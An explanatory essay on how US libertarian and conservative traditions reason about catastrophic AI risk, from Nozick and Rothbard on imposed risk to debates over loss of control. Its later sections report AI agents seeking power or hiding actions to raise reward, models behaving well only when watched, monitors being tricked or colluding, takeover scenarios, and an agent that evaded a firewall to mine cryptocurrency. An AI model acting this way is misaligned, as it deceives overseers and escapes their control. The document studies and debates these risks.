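# How libertarian and conservative policy traditions reason about catastrophic AI risk

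## Who are the free-market and conservative voices on AI, and what does each start from?

Libertarians and conservatives in the United States disagree among themselves about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) may become and what government should do about the danger. This disagreement matters because Republicans have held the White House since January 2025, and AI systems have grown rapidly more capable in that time. Luke Nicastro wrote in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* in August 2026 that politicians, commentators and voters are still making up their minds about AI. A politician's position on it is therefore harder to predict than one on abortion or taxes.

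Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Misuse is when people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers or designing a pathogen. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not choose, in ways they cannot stop. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a policy paper of June 2026, lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among the risks that frontier rules should cover. A catastrophic risk is the chance of extreme damage, such as mass deaths or losses in the trillions of dollars. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Some prominent writers on the right fear catastrophe but dismiss talk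 of extinction.

### Free-market writers and their vocabulary

Free-market and libertarian writers start from individual liberty. They presume that people should be free to build, sell and use what they like, and that anyone who wants to restrict them must justify it. Most work at think tanks: the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia. They first ask whether a proposed AI rule would do more damage than the technology it restrains. They often conclude that it would, based on a handful of ideas, mostly from economics, that writers in the other groups borrow or dispute.

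Permissionless innovation is the rule that anyone may try a new technology by default, and that law deals with problems as they appear. Adam Thierer, now at R Street, did much to popularize the phrase. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", while targeted law handles specific abuses. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the opposite default, the precautionary principle, as decisive government action against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. Much of the argument over frontier AI is about whether Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats applies.

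The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a deeper defense of the permissive default. In a 1945 essay he argued that each person in an economy knows a little about local circumstances, that nobody can gather all this knowledge in one place, and that prices let people coordinate anyway. Applied to AI, the argument implies that an agency writing detailed rules for a young technology is guessing at facts that developers and users will discover only by trying things. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, reasons in much the same way. In May 2026 he urged the Trump administration to avoid rigid rules that could smother AI before anyone fully understands its benefits, though he denied that a light touch means doing nothing. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, also favors learning in small steps and asks for "rights-respecting, iterative governance". Catastrophe is an awkward subject for this tradition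 because learning by trial and error depends on people being able to recover from their errors.

Public choice is the economic study of officials and voters as self-interested actors. Its practitioners ask what a real agency, with a budget to defend and politicians to please, would do with a new power, and they refuse to compare a flawed market with an ideal government. In July, the Cato Institute (2026) applied this method to proposals for an AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. Cato warned that such a regulator would likely punish companies out of political favor, and that the temptation would be especially strong because AI produces speech.

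Regulatory capture is a related failure, in which a regulator's rules come to serve the firms it regulates, usually the largest ones. An expensive licensing process may be a nuisance to a company with a large legal staff but put a start-up out of business. Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that technology enthusiasts accuse established AI developers like Anthropic of using safety talk to win rules that would hobble small companies and open-source projects.

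An externality is a cost that the parties to a transaction ignore because it falls on others, such as the harm to people downstream when a factory pollutes a river. Free-market economists accept that externalities can justify law, though many prefer property rights and lawsuits to a regulator. Winter and Bullock count the gravest AI risks, those to national security and social stability, among the externalities that markets handle poorly. If they are right, free-market economics itself gives libertarians a reason to support public action. Public choice economists can reply that government may handle the same risks poorly too, so the question becomes which remedy fails least.

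### Federalists, hawks, populists and investors

Federalist conservatives start by asking whether the states or the federal government has the authority to decide. The Constitution leaves to the states the powers it does not give to the national government, and federalists see that division as itself a protection of liberty. That principle was tested in mid-2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on AI-specific state laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, celebrated the vote by tweeting "WE DID IT," according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

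Some who voted that way had reasons other than states' rights. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* describes advocates of states' rights and opponents of Big Tech as allies against libertarians. Vice President JD Vance, quoted in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, said he "could kinda go both ways" because he disliked the rules California might write but wanted Tennessee to be able to protect its country musicians. Many libertarians would accept central authority here as the lesser burden. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that September that Congress should promptly set a national AI framework.

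National-security conservatives start from the state's duty to defend the country, and judge a measure by whether it would strengthen or weaken the United States against China. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute belong to this group. A writer in UnHerd traces it partly to the first Trump administration, which in 2019 issued the first executive order on AI and justified it on grounds of economic and national security. Justen doubts that these conservatives are a distinct group, since nearly everyone in Washington invokes "beat China", whether to defend regulation or to oppose it. He is right that the slogan doesn't set them apart, but both institutes oppose selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers even though they are otherwise friendly to the industry. Their support for a position that costs the industry money is reasonable evidence that they are acting on principle.

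Populist and religious conservatives put the worth of the ordinary person first, as worker, parent and child of God. Their best-known politicians and broadcasters are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that America is "founded on the idea of the common man". WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* contrasted that line with the flattery technology executives were offering the president down the street that day. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes the internet safer for children, gave the religious version in The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, saying that everything else, including economic freedom, rests on human dignity. Because these conservatives reverse the libertarian order of priorities, they first ask who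 will bear AI's burdens and who will rule through it. Their proposals range from limits on children's chatbots to far broader restraints.

Humans First, one organization in this group, says it speaks for Trump's base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the organization has any influence in the White House. More conventional Republicans have taken up part of the group's case. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, he argues for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and calls inaction "a very risky gamble".

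The tech right consists of investors and founders, most of them from Silicon Valley, who moved toward Trump before or during his second term. Its leading figures are Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar. They believe that technology is the main source of human improvement, so delaying it harms people, such as patients for whom a cure arrives too late. They ask of any safety proposal how much it would slow AI developers. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarizes their position as abundance through AI, suspicion that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and a single federal law in place of state ones. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a political spending network that, by Gage's count, lost all three competitive races it entered in the November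 2026 general election.

The tech right and libertarians take the same side on most AI bills, and outsiders often mistake the former for the latter, but they disagree about government favors. Nicastro describes techno-optimists as readily equating the interests of the biggest AI companies with America's and wanting a national commitment to AI infrastructure, and says some would let the government own shares in AI firms. A student of public choice would find each of those positions alarming.

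### Three camps or five groups?

Older accounts of the right divided it into libertarians and traditionalists. In the early 1960s the political theorist Frank Meyer defended "fusionism", an alliance of the two held together by shared roots and a common enemy. A writer in City Journal thinks the tech right and the populist right now fill those roles and must also cooperate. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, in effect replies that their alliance is over because the partners held rival views of what a human being is, and AI made the difference impossible to ignore.

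Nicastro adds a middle camp, making three. The Skeptics are mostly religious or populist and see more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. He names Hawley and two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists are the smallest camp but have the most influence, through money, energy and government posts. The moderates are the majority and include most elected Republicans. They are pro-business by habit and usually side with the optimists, but they will make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for electricity. Nicastro thinks Senator Ted Cruz of Texas reached this position by reflection, but that many of his colleagues hold it because they have not given AI much thought.

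Nicastro's skeptics correspond closely to the populist and religious group, and his techno-optimists to the tech right. His moderates match none of the five groups, because they share a temperament and a voting record but no first principle about AI. Libertarian think tanks have no camp of their own. Their conclusions would put them among the optimists, but a Cato scholar may oppose an AI agency because he distrusts agencies, and have no view on whether AI will cure cancer. Federalists are also spread across the camps. On the hawks, Nicastro himself says that the dispute over chip exports cuts across his camps, with Sacks supporting the sales and the American Enterprise Institute opposing them.

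Nicastro sorts people into camps by how fast they want AI to develop, which is useful for predicting votes. Their reasons matter more for arguments about catastrophe, because two opponents of the same bill may change their minds on quite different evidence. He says the Skeptics worry about jobs, concentrated power, and harm to families and communities. He doesn't include misuse or loss of control among their worries, though he mentions homemade weapons of mass destruction as one of AI's general possibilities.

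Even organizations can be hard to classify. Nicastro calls the Alliance for a Better Future socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Gage lists the same Alliance as a pro-AI group allied with the tech right's spending network.

Dean Ball is the clearest example of an author who fits several labels. He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. In June 2026 he told Axios that he would lead a new team at OpenAI on frontier policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Nicastro considers him perhaps the most eloquent of the techno-optimists. Ball gives a more divided account of himself in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional in May. He calls himself a libertarian in most ways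 that matter for policy and regards the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", but he is also a conservative who distrusts grand schemes to remake the world, including libertarian ones. He writes that he thinks as a classical liberal and loves as a conservative, and that he does not expect to reconcile the two.

Ball's policy combines hawkish and libertarian reasoning. He opposes almost all AI regulation, rejects pauses and bans, and is skeptical of existential risk, but he makes an exception for catastrophic misuse. One reason for the exception is national defense, the hawks' starting point. As a remedy, he proposes private institutions that would stand between the state and the AI companies, because he shares the libertarian fear of what the state would do if it alone had AI.

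### Chronology

- July 23, 2025: AI Action Plan, according to Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.
- December 2025: executive order against state AI laws, according to Justen.
- June 2, 2026: executive order on voluntary federal vetting of new models, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: voluntary safety accord between Trump and AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
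- December 3, 2026: first deadlines under the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

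## When may government forbid a risky act before anyone is harmed?

Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats does not specify how likely and how imminent a harm must be before anyone may use force to prevent it. Libertarian philosophers argued about this long before frontier AI existed, using factories, reactors and dangerous drivers as examples.

Many libertarians follow John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, in holding that each person owns his body and whatever he has justly acquired, and that nobody may trespass on either without his consent. On this view, a punch is plainly a trespass, but it is much less clear whether exposing someone to a one-in-a-million chance of being punched also counts as one.

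### Nozick on risk and compensation

Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, wrote the best-known treatment of this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he was responding to the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that every state violates rights. Nozick wanted to show that a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, could exist without violating rights.

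In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a territory where most people hire the same private protection agency and a few independents enforce their own rights. An independent might punish the wrong person, and the victim might be dead before anyone could check. Nozick thinks the agency can be justified in stopping the independent beforehand if such a mistake is likely enough, even if it isn't certain. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that, in his view, private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to open conflict or the fear of it, so the agency may ban it but must compensate those it restrains. Nozick needs a general account of risk to defend this position.

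Robert Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. If the law allowed every crossing on those terms, some culprits would escape without paying. A thief who gains $1,000 per theft and gets caught one time in ten comes out ahead unless his net loss when caught is more than $9,000. The rule would also be unfair to victims who do get paid. Suppose an owner would accept $100 for the use of his field and a neighbor would pay up to $500. Bargaining would settle on a price somewhere between, but a neighbor who may simply take and compensate pays $100 and keeps the whole gain.

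Nozick finds fear the more interesting objection to allowing harmful acts as long as the victim is compensated. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim lucky. But if he learns that a stranger may break his arm next month and then pay him $2,000, he will spend the month afraid. Many people who are never attacked would share his fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. Money also cannot make up for some injuries, and the person who causes an injury may not have enough to pay for it.

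The opposite rule, a ban on every boundary crossing without prior consent, also fails. Careful people would face punishment for accidents, and consent is often impossible to get because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. Nozick observes that mines and trains expose passers-by to as much danger as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, yet people allow them because they are valuable.

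Nozick doubts that a believer in natural rights can draw the legal line at some level of expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, because in that tradition even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody is an expected harm of more than a penny, so if the line were set at a penny, nearly every driver would be violating nearly everyone's rights.

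The law can forbid a risky act outright, allow it if the actor pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes to the danger. Nozick considers payment to everyone fairer but enormously cumbersome. When a ban is warranted, he proposes the principle of compensation, under which those who gain safety from the ban must make up for the disadvantage it imposes on the person they restrain. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and he loses a great deal in a society built around cars, so the people he no longer endangers owe him something like the cost of taxis. People owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer who loses the use of a dangerous process but has other profitable ones, because losing his best option does not disadvantage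 him compared with how other people normally live.

Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for the state fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, someone who already accepts that government exists can still use Nozick's account of what government owes the people it restrains.

### Rothbard's overt act and Railton's dilemma

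Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, proposes a simpler rule that permits force only against someone who has begun an overt act of aggression against a person or his property. Pointing a gun at someone qualifies. Frowning at him from across the street does not, however much it frightens him, and neither does owning a weapon or making vague threats about the future. Rothbard quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett's formula that the act "must be more than 'risky.'"

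The obvious objection is that people must then wait while danger grows. Rothbard replies that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If someone must wait for his neighbor's overt act before using force, he faces more risk from the neighbor, but the neighbor faces less risk of being shot in mistaken self-defense. Rothbard adds that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare two people's risks or add them up for a whole society. This claim is hard to accept from Rothbard, who approves of insurance, because insurers set premiums by comparing risks.

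Once harm is done, Rothbard favors strict liability, under which a person pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful, but he limits this liability in several ways. The victim must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this particular defendant caused the harm, and a statistical correlation is not enough. Only the individuals who caused the harm are liable, never their employer. A factory that was already polluting when its neighbors arrived has earned the right to keep polluting at the same level. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, thinks that for practical purposes the article "completely vitiated" Rothbard's earlier hard line against pollution.

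The philosopher Peter Railton (1985) offers a reason why such retreats are hard to avoid. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, he argues that Lockean rights are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about risk. Smoke that drifts onto a neighbor's land crosses a boundary, so a Lockean theory would forbid much ordinary industry, despite its reputation for supporting laissez-faire. But if a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbor and the gun doesn't fire, he has damaged nothing, and it is hard to explain what he did wrong under a theory that considers only damage. Railton thinks this laxity should especially trouble anyone who bases such rights on respect for persons. He finds that the various repairs he considers generally raise more problems than they solve.

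Lercher (2007) later tries to answer both halves of the objection in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, which defends a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or on purpose, and a liberty to act in ways that avoid all three. Under this proposal, the careful factory may operate, and the roulette player has wronged his neighbor even if the gun doesn't fire. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful, and libertarians have never agreed on who that should be.

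### One developer and a million strangers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million strangers who never consented to the risk. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If the victims could be any of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance of dying is about one in eight million, which is lower than the average American's chance of dying in traffic in half a day.

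Rothbard's rule would probably allow the release. A follower who wanted to stop it could argue that it is like pulling the trigger of a gun with one bullet in a thousand chambers. But Barnett's test requires an act that tends "in some substantial degree" to accomplish the crime, and few people would call one in 1,000 substantial. After a disaster, the survivors could sue if they could prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, but they would have to collect from individual employees, none of whom could pay for a million lives. If a terrorist had used the model to kill people, the terrorist would be the aggressor and the developer would presumably owe nothing.

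Nozick's arguments tend to support a ban. At $13 million a life, a million deaths come to $13 trillion. No company has that much, so a promise to pay the victims afterwards is worthless unless the law requires the developer to insure and some insurer can bear the loss. A large developer might be able to pay everyone in advance, since the expected loss is $13 billion, or about $1.60 for each person alive. But $1.60 would not compensate the people who die, and the developer would be setting the price itself without asking anyone, which is the unfairness Nozick objected to in the case of the field.

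The developer's best defense comes from a footnote in which Nozick allows that a low enough probability may dispel the fear. But he also notes that many risks, each too small to frighten anyone, can add up to a frightening total. If ten developers each released one such model a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a decade would be nearly 10 percent. It would be hard to say which developer was responsible for the public's fear, and Nozick admits that a society without a central authority has no obvious way to decide which of them may proceed.

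Nozick's answer about the manufacturer suggests that the public would owe the developer no compensation for banning a model if the company had safer ones to sell. A start-up with a single product would have a somewhat better claim.

In real disputes nobody knows that the figure is one in 1,000, and much depends on who has to prove what. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), from the same issue of the Cato Journal as Rothbard's article, discusses who should bear the burdens of argument when people disagree about the risk from something like a reactor or a dam. Rothbard puts the whole burden on the accuser. An AI developer has most of the evidence about its new model, so his rule would reward the company for not investigating the model's risks thoroughly.

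### Resilience and Pascal's mugging

Many free-market writers set rights aside and ask which policy leaves people better off. Their standard argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Wildavsky preferred resilience where people know little about what will go wrong. He argued that a society that spends heavily on imagined dangers has less left for the ones that arrive, and that richer societies tend to be safer. He also thought the same technologies bring both danger and safety, so people who refuse every trial that might go wrong also give up protection. He accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood.

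James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, borrowed a similar contrast from the institute's founder, Fred Smith, and applied it to AI in *Rules for Robots* (2023). Broughel wants anyone who proposes a regulation to demonstrate a problem, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. One way to rank them is to compare the risks a rule removes with the risks it creates. As a warning, he cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, causing many deaths in poor countries.

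Broughel compares resilience with prevention in eight scenarios. He finds that resilience does better in four and that prevention is never unambiguously better, so he makes resilience the default. The tally is weak evidence about extreme cases because it gives a scenario in which AI threatens everyone the same weight as one in which AI turns out harmless.

Broughel is more persuasive when he warns against "Pascal's mugging." The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks payment is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Broughel thinks some arguments about extinction work the same way, because the loss is so vast that any sacrifice seems justified to make it slightly less likely. In such cases,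 he would stop relying on cost-benefit analysis and ask for empirical evidence that the danger exists and that the remedy would work.

The charge of Pascal's mugging fits some arguments about AI risk but not others. A one in 1,000 chance is not remote by the standards of ordinary safety policy. American nuclear regulators have long used one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. The charge fits much better when an argument relies on a one in a trillion chance and has nothing to support it except the size of the loss. Published estimates of the chance that AI will take over range from negligible to better than even, so people who disagree about whether the charge applies often disagree about the probability.

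Broughel's request for evidence is hard to meet for harms that can happen only once. He concedes that society may get a single chance to respond to an existential risk, and that waiting for problems to emerge may not work there, "although presumably there will be early signs." His position depends heavily on that presumption. Wildavsky's method works if dangerous systems fail in small ways first, because people can learn from those failures, but it doesn't work if the first serious failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it. A catastrophe that killed a million people would fall between these cases, because the survivors could investigate and change the law, but too late to prevent those deaths.

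Resilience measures such as hardened computer networks and quick vaccine production could keep an attack from becoming a catastrophe, and they don't require anyone to predict which model will cause the harm. They do much less against an AI system that can evade them, or that has already taken control of the people and machines meant to operate them. The case for acting beforehand against that danger is strong, provided that the action works. Broughel objects that it may not, since a pause could hold back careful developers and give the lead to a rogue state or a criminal group. This is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but a weaker one to testing a particular model before its release.

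He also makes a larger exception than his rhetoric suggests. He thinks the most stringent oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. The harm in the developer's case is devastating and irreversible, so his verdict would depend on whether a one-in-1,000 chance counts as fairly likely. An economist who simply added up lives would approve the release if the model could be expected to save comfortably more than 1,000. Nozick would ask why patients may benefit from a cure that puts strangers at risk without their consent.

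### The conservative argument from prudence

Traditional conservatives distrust calculations of this kind. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the statesman Edmund Burke argued that old institutions contain more experience than any one reformer can gather, and that people should pull them down only with "infinite caution." He described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and the unborn. That makes the present generation a trustee, who may take ordinary risks with the estate but may not stake all of it on one bet, even at good odds.

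In his essay *On Being Conservative* (1956), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott turned this temperament into something closer to a set of tests. He argued that every innovation brings a sure loss and only a possible gain, so the innovator has to show that the change will do good on balance. He preferred small, slow changes that addressed a specific defect, with pauses for people to see the results and adjust.

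The rapid deployment of AI does badly on nearly all of these tests. It is changing work and schooling at the same time, and its promoters promise general abundance more often than they promise to fix a particular problem. But a new federal agency that could license every advanced model would also be a large, sudden change that is hard to undo. Dean Ball's suspicion of grand schemes belongs to the same tradition.

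Oakeshott might have worried more about the agency. He wanted government to act as an umpire, and he thought a person could consistently be conservative about government and radical in almost every other activity. An AI investor could quote him with some justification. Populists reply that a technology that changes how everyone lives, whether or not they choose to use it, is no longer a private matter.

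Prudence does not set a probability at which the developer must stop, but it favors reversible steps by both government and developers. Broughel suggests that any licensing law should contain a sunset provision, so that it lapses unless there is strong evidence that it is succeeding. A conservative could similarly ask the developer to release the model to a few users first, watch what happens, and keep the power to withdraw it. A developer gives up that power when it publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

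## Do they accept that AI could escape human control?

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four premises, and anyone who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion:

- Developers will soon build AI systems that are more capable than people at most intellectual work.
- The goals these systems pursue may differ from the ones their developers intended.
- Such a system could resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.
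- People could not recover afterwards.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) gave one of the most urgent versions of the argument on September 9, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI companies could take from several months to several years to fully automate their own research. Automated researchers would then improve the software that produces more and better automated researchers. If that loop is strong enough, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade and result in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, which may teach the agents to seek power or hide what they have done whenever that raises the reward. Unless developers get much better at alignment, the work of making an AI system hold reliably to a given set of values, Christiano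 expects people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and he writes that most people could die as a result.

He puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and says these figures reflect his own beliefs, not a precise model. A steady 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years, so he evidently expects the risk to grow. Even the one-year figure is far too high for anyone who accepts it to dismiss the argument as a Pascal's mugging.

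### Capable machines and their goals

Dean Ball accepts the premise about AI's capability. In *2023*, an essay from early 2026, he says he fully believes that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects that they will do it within ten years.

David Sacks has disputed a stronger version of the premise, that one model will improve itself and leave its rivals behind. In August 2025 he wrote on X that predictions of doom had assumed this, but the leading models were at similar levels. That is some evidence against one developer pulling far ahead. It doesn't show that the leading models will all stop short of superhuman ability, and several uncontrolled systems might be no safer than one.

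The premise about goals has met more resistance. *AI's Future*, a 2023 essay in the classical-liberal legal magazine Law & Liberty, considers a malevolent AI and an indifferent one, and finds both implausible. It argues that evolution gave humans a will to dominate, but that intelligence does not logically require one, so a designed machine need not have it. It also doubts that an indifferent AI could be superintelligent and yet so ignorant of what it was doing that it destroyed humanity by accident.

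The usual reply is that understanding a goal is different from sharing it. A good tax lawyer knows exactly what the legislature meant and uses the loophole anyway. An AI system could likewise understand its developers' intentions perfectly while pursuing whatever its training happened to reinforce. It could seek power without an inborn desire for it, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) gives reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, including that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. She sets out the argument for AI risk in order to list its gaps.

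Ball has a better reason for optimism. He argues that customers will pay for alignment because nobody wants to hand their affairs to an agent whose judgment they can't trust. He compares alignment to a car's powertrain, which makes the car worth buying, rather than to airbags, which only make it safer. He concludes that the technical problem is tractable and that progress is on track for the next several years, although he expects developers to muddle through without ever solving it for good.

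The blogger alont answers in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* that customers can pay only for what they can see. A company can demonstrate that its model refuses to help make a bioweapon, but not that the model would behave the same way if nobody were watching, so the market may reward good behavior under observation more than good values. This is a serious gap in Ball's argument, because market discipline works well for faults that customers discover, and a capable system would have reason to hide this one.

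### Could people stop it?

In one of his first posts for Hyperdimensional, in early 2024, Ball argued that an AI trying to take over would need drones, guns or viruses, and that people would notice it acquiring them. They could then destroy its data centers, with help from AI systems of their own. By 2026 he was less sure that people would still be able to shut such a system down. He imagines a future version of Anthropic's model, Claude 10, so embedded in American infrastructure and large organizations that people can hardly picture life without it. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data that contain clear evidence of this dependence. Ball says nobody knows how much harder this would make alignment. He presents the scenario as a caveat about alignment, but it also weakens his earlier argument, because a country that cannot function without an AI system will hesitate to destroy the data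 centers that run it.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the idea that friendly AI systems would fight hostile ones. It objects that misaligned systems could cooperate with each other, and that an AI assigned to monitor them could be tricked or could join them.

Ball's main argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over the world even if nobody had built safeguards against it. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, and he denies that it can substitute for knowledge. A child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not invent modern science within a few decades, because the observations it rests on had not been made. Some knowledge also cannot be reached by reasoning. Ball doubts that any intelligence could predict exactly where rivers would run on a dry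 planet 50 years after it acquired an atmosphere and rain, because no calculation is faster than letting the rain fall. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility, and Ball thinks that economies, cells and ecosystems often have it.

Ball also draws on Hayek. Much of the chipmaker TSMC's knowledge is secret, and no single employee has all of it, because some exists only in the way the firm's people work together. An AI trying to take over would need capital, hidden knowledge of this kind, and success in dealing with many unpredictable systems, and it would repeatedly run into human oversight. Ball relies on the combination of these obstacles. He says that if he thought an AI could leap overnight from today's knowledge to fully developed molecular engineering, he too would support a ban on AI development.

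Ball's critics mostly accept that intelligence has limits, but they argue that a takeover would not require AI to come near them. In their view, AI would only have to handle an unpredictable world better than people do, and people manage without perfect foresight. One of Ball's readers commented that the takeover scenario *AI 2027* needs only politicking, factory building and bioweapons. This reader thinks Ball's conclusion follows only if some limit stops AI before it can do all economically useful work, and that Ball has not identified one. A LessWrong commenter added that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause their own extinction.

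alont goes through the obstacles separately. On capital, he cites ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, which got around a firewall during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so. On hidden knowledge, he points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and that nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 photographing confidential designs for the company's newest chips. On speed, he calculates that 10,000 copies of a system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 274 years of thinking in a day.

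Ball could fairly answer that 274 years of thinking is worth little without experiments, which take time and money. This is the best part of his case, and it suggests that a takeover would be slower and more visible than in the most frightening stories. But he has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, and wrote them into federal policy. If those laboratories succeed, they will weaken the constraint he counts on for protection.

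Ball doubts that AI poses an existential risk, but he has conceded one large exception, for biology. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, asked him on Hyperdimensional to explain his doubts. Ball replied that the returns to intelligence are "VERY high, but not infinitely high", and that companies will insist on limiting what any one AI agent knows about their business. But he admitted that people are biologically vulnerable, since an AI could plausibly design a weapon that wiped out humanity. He therefore treats extinction as a biosecurity problem, and he supports strong biosecurity protections in any case.

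### Unreal, distant, or worse in government's hands

Ball comes close to saying that AI takeover is not a real danger, at least outside biology. Other free-market writers have argued that the danger is too remote to act on, or that government would make it worse. People often make these claims together, but different evidence is relevant to each.

In a March 2023 post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument that the risk is remote. He argued that nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would do to Europe, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do now. He considered human extinction one distant possibility among a great many, and thought a clever chain of reasoning leading to it should not impress anyone much. Since he saw no real option of standing still and expected rivals such as China to carry on,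 he thought Americans should go ahead with AI.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days that Cowen had wrongly inferred "it will be fine" from "nobody knows what will happen". If the future is that hard to predict, confidence in a good outcome isn't justified either. Cowen's point about rivals does not depend on forecasting. The long record of technologies that turned out well also supports him, but only weakly, because those technologies were tools that could not pursue goals of their own, and the dispute is about AI that might.

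By 2026 Cowen was willing to forecast that human bottlenecks would hold AI's effect on annual economic growth to about half a percentage point, raising it from roughly 2 percent to 2.5, according to a keynote description reposted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 30 years, the economy would be about 16 percent larger than otherwise. This is a prediction about institutions, and it could be right even if humans lost control of AI, because agents can break into a computer network in a year of ordinary growth.

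John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues from the same uncertainty that government should not regulate AI until people have experience of what it does and what it costs. That is the central conclusion of his essay *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, as Sooran summarizes it in *Cochrane's Law*. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose blog leans libertarian, recommended the essay but said he was "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane (The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*). In the summer of 2026, Cochrane appeared on a Cato podcast about a statement on AI by prominent economists. According to its host, Ryan Bourne, in *That Economists' Statement About AI*, they discussed whether job losses are the biggest risk and whether policymakers are acting too soon.

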